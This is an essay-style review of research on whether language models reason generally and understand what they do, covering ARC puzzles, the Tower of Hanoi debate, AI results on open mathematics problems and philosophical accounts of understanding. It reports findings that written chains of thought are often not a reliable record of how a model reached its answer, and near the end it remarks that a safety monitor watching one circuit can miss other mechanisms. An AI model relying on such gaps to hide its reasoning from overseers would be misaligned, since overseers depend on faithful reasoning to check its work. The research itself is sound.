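ARC scores count correct grids, but a solver can produce a correct grid using a rule the designers didn't intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tested how often this happens. They gave three models the 480 puzzles in ConceptARC, a simpler collection in which each puzzle focuses on one concept, such as "inside" or "same". The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and had to write down their rule as well as the answer.

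In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a rule that found the least frequent numbers, sorted them and took the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but only because of the numbers arbitrarily assigned to the colours. When o3 could use Python, it solved about 76% of the puzzles, and about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. People solved 73%, and about 7% of their correct answers came with such a rule.

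The comparison with people is uncertain, partly because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, the share of unintended rules for people would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as for o3. That is unlikely, but the true share could easily be well above 7%. People also saw pictures, which gave them no reason to sort colours by number. A model may not have used the rule it wrote down, though the answer matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

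The result still affects how to read ARC scores, because a rule that relies on colour codes would fail if someone renumbered the colours. But most of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule. Scores can also underestimate a model. Given pictures, o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%.

A tougher test requires a model to apply one rule many times. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten grids to solve. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved all ten grids in 23% of the puzzles and at least one in 93%. It would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles if it had fully understood some rules and missed the others entirely, and in about 1% if it had an independent 63% chance on each grid. The model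 often seems to have had a rule that worked on only some grids, or to have had the right rule but applied it unreliably.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity after it had read the examples. Puzzles that needed the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to produce similar activity even when they looked different. The activity for a puzzle was closer to that for another puzzle with the same operation than to that for one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity lowered this only to 72%. This is some evidence for an abstraction shared across puzzles, but the researchers haven't tested whether the model uses it.

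They also trained a network with only 18 million weights on the examples for all 1,600 puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it solved all ten for 58%, well ahead of every language model in the study. A small network can therefore do well on such puzzles with enough training, even if it can't learn a new rule from a few examples. The rapid rise in ARC scores may be partly due to training on puzzles of the same kind, although the hidden test sets rule out memorized answers.

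### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the models approached that point, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method didn't help much. If a model had a general method and could apply it reliably, adding a disk should only make the answer longer.

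Critics objected that the longest puzzles mainly test whether a model can make many moves without an error. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve 7 disks in 88% of attempts, 10 disks in 36% and 12 disks in under 2%. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. A reply by Alex Lawsen also pointed out that some answers were too long for the models' output limits, and that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) adds that the Tower of Hanoi follows a fixed recursive pattern, so very long versions test bookkeeping more than reasoning.

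These replies explain much of the collapse, but not why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes the results to a quirk in how companies trained those models, and says models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. If he is right, the failure showed a limit of one generation of models, not of language models in principle. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory had found similar failures, argues that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. His point holds even if these explanations are correct.

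Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed a test that avoids the problem of length. Models write and check short proofs in bare logical notation, and a program checks every step. Some models with similar scores on ordinary mathematics differ greatly on this test. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% and 91% on a standard set of mathematics problems, but 35% and 94% on one of the proof-writing tasks. The standard problems therefore seem to partly measure knowledge of mathematics that doesn't help with unfamiliar symbols.

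Newer models have improved quickly on these proofs, though they still can't do the hardest tasks. Models often have a sound plan for a proof but carry it out badly. They also write steps that they reject when shown those steps alone. A model that used a single general method to judge whether a step follows should reach the same judgment in both settings. But this inconsistency is weak evidence that the models lack such a method, because people also write steps they would reject on a second reading.

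### Open problems in mathematics and physics

A model can't recall the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI took a single attempt to solve the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns whether every network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice.

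These were a few of many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. A system can find a counterexample by trying many candidates, without a long argument, but most of the AI results were of other kinds.

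In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, each of which would take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found errors in the human solutions. Because the problems were chosen in advance, this result includes the model's failures, which a list of solved mathematics problems would leave out.

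Together, these results are strong evidence that models can combine ideas to solve new problems, which was one of the four meanings of "general". A model that could only repeat solutions from its training data could not have solved these problems, because their solutions weren't in that data. The results are weaker evidence that one mechanism serves many subjects. A model built like the network of 1,000 solvers could also prove new theorems if its switch were good at choosing and chaining the many techniques mathematicians have published.

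### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching, which he calls approximate retrieval. On this account, a model has absorbed a huge number of worked solutions and produces text that resembles their steps. The text it writes before answering makes a suitable continuation more likely, much as mumbling related words can help someone remember a name. Models improve fastest at mathematics and code because a program can check the results, which gives training a clear signal about which combinations of steps succeed, even if the model doesn't learn the underlying algorithm.

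The retrieval account fits the older results well. It predicts that GPT-4 should do best on the most common cipher and on answers that are real words, and that it should struggle with a scrambled alphabet. It is less able to explain why accuracy on ciphers fell as the shift grew and then rose again towards 25. A shift of 24 is hardly more common in text than a shift of 12, so retrieval doesn't obviously explain why it would be easier. Counting would explain it, because a shift of 24 can be decoded by moving each letter forward two places.

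Newer results are even harder to explain as retrieval. GPT-5.4 solves nearly all of the scrambled-alphabet problems, and GPT-6 Astra learns games whose rules it has to discover. Even if these models retrieve a method instead of an answer, as a defender of the retrieval account could say, a method that works for any alphabet or for a new game is general by any ordinary standard. The same applies to "stitching together" steps into a proof of something nobody had proved. Defining retrieval broadly enough to cover these cases makes it less distinct from what the other side calls reasoning.

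The part about checkable training signals is easier to test and more plausible. If it is right, models should be much better at proofs and code than at equally abstract problems whose answers nobody can check automatically, such as deciding which of two legal precedents is the better analogy. Marcus also expects the best performance where answers are checkable. But such a gap wouldn't show that models only retrieve, because people also learn faster with reliable feedback, and a model could learn a general method in mathematics without learning to use it in law.

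Kambhampati also points out that ordinary software often guides a model and checks its output, which is a good reason not to credit the model alone with everything such a system produces. This caution applies less to the unit distance result, which Bubeck attributes to the model's own reasoning without a proof checker.

### Whether the written steps do the work

Several experiments have tested how much the content of a chain of thought matters. In a 2025 study described by Quanta Magazine, 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions, and removing half the steps barely lowered their scores. Kambhampati's group found that replacing correct reasoning with irrelevant text didn't harm a model's performance on a formal task. A 2024 study from New York University found that even rows of dots could replace readable steps.

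These findings show that a chain of thought, like Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59, isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but they don't show that the model did no reasoning. If a model works out a result and then checks it by a second route, removing either calculation leaves the answer unchanged, so each seems to have no effect, though removing both could ruin the answer. Intervening on one part of a network at a time can miss shared effects for the same reason. The same figures also mean that 40% to 70% of the steps did have an appreciable effect. Prabhakar and colleagues note that models seem to need special training to use the dots.

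In the cipher experiment, GPT-4's answers depended strongly on the letters it wrote out, but also on what words usually look like. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy dropped to about what it had been with no written steps. But for common words at a shift of 13, it wrote a fully correct sequence of letters for only 16 of 100 words and gave the right answer for 70. If the letters spelled something close to "mariner", it could still answer "mariner". With nonsense strings, the same tendency to produce plausible words sometimes led it to give a wrong answer after writing the correct letters.

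How much a model depends on its written steps should also vary with the problem. A model that can nearly solve a school mathematics question in a single pass loses little accuracy when half its steps are removed. A proof with many dependent steps won't fit into a single pass, so the model should rely on its written steps much more.

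## What the evidence implies about understanding

A model that solves open problems in mathematics might seem to understand mathematics, but success alone leaves room for doubt about how it succeeded. The most developed argument that language models understand things therefore starts from their internal mechanisms. It has three premises:

1. To understand a subject is to grasp the connections that unify its facts.
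2. Some mechanisms in language models unify facts.
3. Those mechanisms help produce the models' answers.

If all three are true, language models have some understanding. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz defend an argument of this kind in the 2026 version of their paper.

Many philosophers support the first premise. Wittgenstein described understanding as "seeing connections", and more recent accounts describe it as a grasp of how things are related. For example, someone who has memorized the dates of 200 eclipses knows many facts, but someone who knows how the Sun, Earth and Moon move can derive all those dates from the motions and can also say what would change if the Moon's orbit were tilted differently.

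### Concepts, states of the world and principles

In support of the second premise, Beckmann and Queloz describe three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism. The lowest is conceptual understanding, which means recognizing the same thing under many descriptions. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Another feature in that model responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, so it seems to represent transport links in general.

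A sceptic can object that a feature may affect what the model writes without being about the bridge. To count as a concept, the feature must be something that can be applied wrongly, which isn't true of a mere correlation. Beckmann and Queloz reply that training selects internal states for what they contribute to predictions, much as evolution selected hearts for pumping blood. If training kept the feature because it tracked the bridge, the model made a mistake when it called itself the bridge after researchers forced the feature to be active. This account of error is reasonable, but it depends on researchers having identified what the feature tracks.

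The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), a later paper by the same two philosophers, gives an example from the work of Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. Its first choice was visual disturbances. The model reached that answer through a diagnosis rather than directly from the words in the prompt. The symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and those activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the first choice became decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis of gallbladder or bile duct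 disease.

This is good evidence that the model used a connection between the disease and its symptoms. But it comes from a single prompt, and understanding preeclampsia also involves knowing its causes, course and treatment.

Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares the Othello network, which represents a board that changes with each move, to a climate model. An expert can find jet streams in a climate model's output, yet nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. They reply that a simple probe can read the network's board, that its directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that editing the board changes the predicted moves. The effect of editing is the strongest evidence that the network uses the board, but it doesn't distinguish the network from a climate model, because moving a jet stream in a climate model would also change the weather it predicts.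 A defender could say that both systems understand a little, or that understanding requires more than an accurate simulation.

At the highest tier, principled understanding, a single rule accounts for many facts. The main example is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 comes to 126 and wraps round to 13. The network first memorized its training sums and later grokked. By then it represented each number as an angle, and it scored each possible answer $c$ to $a + b$ roughly as

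$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The sum covers five values of $k$, each corresponding to a circle on which the numbers go round $k$ times. The right answer scores 1 on every circle. With $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. With $k = 30$, it scores only −0.10, but some other wrong answers score close to 1. Combining several circles distinguishes the right answer because no wrong answer scores close to 1 on all of them, so one formula replaces a table of 12,769 sums.

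That network could do nothing else, but Queloz and Beckmann also describe a shared mechanism in a real language model. According to Feucht and colleagues (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6, and later layers convert 14 into February. The researchers had expected the model to use a separate 12-position circle for months. This is one of the clearest cases of a model using one mechanism for several tasks, although all of them are addition.

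Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding "crystallized", because it is fixed once training ends. "Fluid" understanding would mean finding a new principle while working on a problem. They cite language models' past trouble with ARC puzzles as a sign that the models have little fluid understanding. That evidence is now out of date, since the best models solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, though a model may produce a correct grid without having found the intended rule.

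Inferring understanding from mechanism also seems to imply that a pocket calculator understands addition, since it has a compact mechanism that covers every sum and produces its answers. One response is to accept this and say that understanding comes in degrees, with the calculator near the bottom. Another is to require that the system found the connections itself, which the clock network did and the calculator didn't. A third is to say that grasping a connection requires conscious awareness, in which case evidence about circuits can't settle whether a system understands. The first response is the simplest, but it makes understanding more common than most people think it is.

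### Whether meaning needs contact with the world

An older objection to the first premise is that a system could connect symbols perfectly without knowing what any of them mean. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who answers Chinese messages by following an enormous rule book. The answers make sense, but the person understands no Chinese. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued similarly that a language model trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside it.

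A common reply to Searle is that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the person inside doesn't. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) discusses this reply and similarly treats a network together with its input and output procedures as the system that may understand. The reply weakens Searle's example but doesn't solve Harnad's problem, since the whole room also contains only symbols.

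Another reply is that some meaning comes from connections between concepts. Part of understanding "bachelor" is knowing that it implies "man" and "unmarried", and a model can learn this from text. The reply is less convincing for "red" or "pain".

A model's features may also be connected to the world indirectly, through text. Freeborn considers several theories on which an internal state is about something if it varies reliably with that thing and the system uses this relationship. What people write about the Golden Gate Bridge depends on the bridge, so a feature learned from their writing also depends on it. Bender and Koller's argument applies less directly to current models, many of which take in images, run code and receive the results. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, models learn the rules by experiment.

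The objection is partly testable. Keller and Eisenmann describe a puzzle in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so the person should expect chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to recognize that the person would now know what it contained. Pi and colleagues (2025) traced many errors on such altered puzzles to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world. A system that has learned only from language has never seen a transparent bag and may not infer that people can see through it. Stating this in the prompt corrected many of the errors.

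Learning only from text therefore seems to be a disadvantage, but words can partly make up for it. That is hard to explain if words mean nothing to the model, although a defender of the objection could say the added sentence was just a stronger cue for the expected answer.

Contact with the outside world matters least for the abstractions most relevant to general reasoning. The tokens in an ABA puzzle refer to nothing, and the relation between them, sameness, holds within the prompt, so a model has direct access to everything the puzzle is about. The objection that models lack contact with the world is therefore much stronger against the claim that a model understands colour or pain than against the claim that it understands sameness, order or addition.

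### Several mechanisms for one question

The third premise is true of many answers, but "help produce" is a weak claim, because a mechanism that unifies facts may contribute to an answer and still be outweighed by other mechanisms. Queloz and Beckmann describe studies of syllogisms that found a circuit for judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the premises are about. Other mechanisms in the same model respond to whether the statements are plausible, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits.

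In other cited work on matching brackets, unreliable mechanisms in the model overwhelmed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the model already contained a good method, even though its answers hadn't shown it.

Correct answers can also be misleading evidence of understanding. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which certain actors' names were correlated with one of the two labels. The model did well, but swapping one actor's name for another often reversed its classification.

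Queloz and Beckmann call this arrangement "polyphonic", echoing the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's account of the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays, where each panel of jurors corresponds to a layer and a shared table of notes corresponds to the residual stream. A fresh panel arrives each morning, reads the notes, adds its own and leaves. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides or sees the whole case, and different groups of jurors could have reached the same result, but on the last day the jury has to give a single verdict.

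It would be a mistake to look for the one part of a language model that understands a task. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, each time discouraging the reuse of connections already found. They found several sets with little overlap. Even crude rules can be part of a good method, as when Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit.

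On the polyphonic account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry", meaning mechanisms that match the structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers. The model must contain such mechanisms, the case must activate them, the model must apply them correctly, and they must control the answer. The mechanisms can differ from case to case. Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its mechanisms are) from its hold (how reliably those mechanisms determine what the model does).

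Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always gave legal turns, but some of its routes implied impossible streets, and it did badly when forced to take detours. They concluded that it had not learned the true map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the network's activity. On unfamiliar routes, the network represented its own position on the map too weakly, and noise sometimes shifted that representation to the wrong intersection. On this reading, the network had a deep understanding of the street map, but that understanding only weakly influenced its behaviour.

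### Whether the question is idle

Queloz and Beckmann argue that we need the concept of understanding to decide when to trust a model, although some researchers think only the quality of its answers matters. They give the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis. Even if the model scored 95% on a medical benchmark, it could have used shortcuts that fail for this patient. The doctor can't simply check its record on similar patients, because which patients count as similar depends on the disease, which the doctor doesn't yet know. The remaining option is to ask how the model reaches its answers, and whether it responds to the causes of disease or only to the way people write about disease. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who draws this distinction is already using the concept of understanding, even if they avoid the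 word.

Suppose two models are each tested on 1,000 patients, 940 typical and 60 unusual. The first gets 95% right in both groups. The second gets all the typical cases right but only 10 of the unusual ones, or 17%. Both score 95% overall, but their difference on unusual patients matters a great deal because those are the patients doctors are most likely to want help with.

The argument shows that people need to distinguish methods that will hold up from methods that won't. It defends the word "understanding" less well, because a critic could talk about robust and fragile methods instead and lose little. The doctor can't inspect the model's circuits during a consultation. Queloz and Beckmann accept behavioural tests, such as trying new cases or changing details that should make no difference, as partial evidence.

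Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects both the view that these models think like humans and the view that they understand nothing. Lin suggests asking instead which tasks a system can reliably perform and what kind of agency people are attributing to it. These questions are easier to answer than questions about circuits, and for routine work they are probably enough. For the puzzling patient, this approach has the same problem as the benchmark, because a record of reliability helps only if the new case resembles the old ones.

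### An internal model that tracks real patterns

Freeborn's account covers any system that makes predictions. A system understands some property of a subject if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the subject.
- That model tracks the property without memorizing it.
- Stable links connect parts of the model to parts of the subject.
- The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

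Freeborn offers a test for the second condition. If $\omega$ is a situation, $\hat{p}(\omega)$ is the system's prediction and $\pi$ is a change that shouldn't affect the answer, then a system that isn't just memorizing should satisfy

$$\hat{p}(\omega) \approx \hat{p}(\pi(\omega))$$

for all such changes within the relevant range. GPT-4 came close to passing a test of this kind when Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits in its puzzles with other symbols. The model that judged syllogisms partly by their plausibility failed one, because changing what an argument is about doesn't change whether it is valid.

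On this account, understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn trained two small systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky, which captured real regularities but did not describe its orbit. The second had to account for the same positions with an elliptical orbit, and estimated a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern values of about 687 and 0.093. Freeborn grants that this system had much of Kepler's insight built in, so it isn't clear how much of the result came from learning.

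Freeborn concludes that neural networks often have real but "fractured" understanding, made of regularities that hold locally and are largely unrelated. A collection of arithmetic heuristics counts as partial understanding because it captures genuine patterns, though they don't extend to all numbers. Applying the account to language models requires asking first whether a model understands language, and then whether that gives it an understanding of the world that language describes.

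### A correct rule and a bad rhyme

The two accounts can be compared on a case from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis and colleagues. As Queloz and Beckmann describe it, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

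A person who could explain the scheme and spot the mistake would normally be able to avoid it. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the model had only an illusion of understanding. They call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake village fronts the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

Queloz and Beckmann think this goes too far, because the model could explain the rule and recognize the error. They think it didn't understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft", because no reliable mechanism controlled that choice. But we can't tell from the bad rhyme whether the model lacked a mechanism for rhyming, failed to activate it, applied it wrongly or overruled it. Queloz and Beckmann also treat explaining and writing as separate abilities, so understanding shown in one needn't carry over to the other. Similarly, Claude can add and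 can explain a way to add, but the two aren't connected, and it describes its own method incorrectly.

Freeborn's conditions lead to a similar conclusion about the poem, because the model failed to work out a suitable last word. The conclusion about the model as a whole depends on what it is supposed to understand. If it is supposed to understand rhyme schemes, explaining, checking and writing all test the same thing, and inconsistent performance shows limited understanding. If it is only supposed to understand which lines should rhyme, it may understand that well and still be bad at finding rhymes.

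The accounts therefore agree about the bad line and differ mainly in what to investigate next. Freeborn's leads to more tests with varied poems, to find where the model's grasp of the pattern fails. The polyphonic account leads to a search inside the model for a rhyming mechanism that was overridden. A simple experiment that would help with both is to have the model draft the poem, check its own rhymes and revise. If most of the errors disappeared, the model already had the ability it needed and was failing to use it. A single bad rhyme is weak evidence about how often this happens.

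### Understanding without generality

A system could understand many subjects without having any general method. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish understanding from abstract reasoning that works in every domain, and their argument requires only that a mechanism unify the facts of one subject. The network of 1,000 perfect solvers understands clock arithmetic if its solver for that subject uses the circles that Nanda and colleagues found, but not if the solver stores a table of answers, like Block's machine. The other solvers make no difference to this, so each one has to be judged separately.

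Such a network would not understand what its subjects have in common. It might predict how both gravity and sound weaken with distance without ever connecting the two. For that reason, Krakauer and colleagues would not call it intelligent, but whether it understands gravity is a separate question.

The answer also depends on how finely one divides the subjects. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 covers its tiny topic perfectly, but seems too small to count as understanding arithmetic. Under both accounts, anyone who attributes understanding to a model should therefore say what it understands and over what range of cases.

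A general reasoner could also understand almost nothing about particular subjects. A machine that draws every valid conclusion from any premises in formal notation would reason without error about apples and institutions, but it would know only what was in the premises about them. It might understand logic, but not botany or government. It could work out a great deal from a good botany textbook, so a general method makes a subject easier to understand but does not provide that understanding by itself.

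Real models may fall between these extremes. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Venhoff and colleagues (2026), who found that a reasoning model's chain of thought consisted of a small set of moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The earlier model, before reasoning training, already had internal activity for each move. The researchers trained a simple classifier to choose the next move and push the earlier model's activity in that direction, which closed most of the gap between the two models. In this case, reasoning training seems to have taught the model mainly when to use abilities it already had. The switch in the network of 1,000 solvers likewise selects which ability to use, and getting better at this selection can make a model more general without deepening its understanding of any one subject.

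### Trusting an answer outside tested ground

The distinction between generality and understanding affects how far to trust a model in a new area. Strong results in mathematics are good evidence that a model will handle new mathematics, but weaker evidence that it will handle contract law, unless it uses the same mechanisms for both. A general method would justify some confidence in both subjects, while separate methods would each need their own evidence.

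A good explanation from a language model is also weaker evidence of understanding than it would be from a person. A student who explains a theorem well can usually apply it, so teachers use explanations to test understanding. The rhyme example suggests that a school choosing an AI tutor should separately test how well it explains ideas, solves problems and finds mistakes in students' work.

When a model fails, the right remedy depends on the cause. If the model has no sound method, it needs more training on the subject. If it has one but other methods override it, further training in when to use it may be enough. If the model couldn't fit the necessary computation into a single pass, a longer chain of thought may help. Monitoring is also difficult because a model can have more than one method for the same task. A safety team that watches one well-understood circuit could raise a false alarm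 when the model gets the same result by another sound method, or miss a case where the circuit is active but doesn't affect the answer.

People can judge some answers without deciding whether the model understood the problem. If a program has checked every step of a proof, the proof is sound even if the model found it by luck. People have to rely on the model's understanding mainly when they can't check the result in time, as with a diagnosis that calls for immediate treatment.
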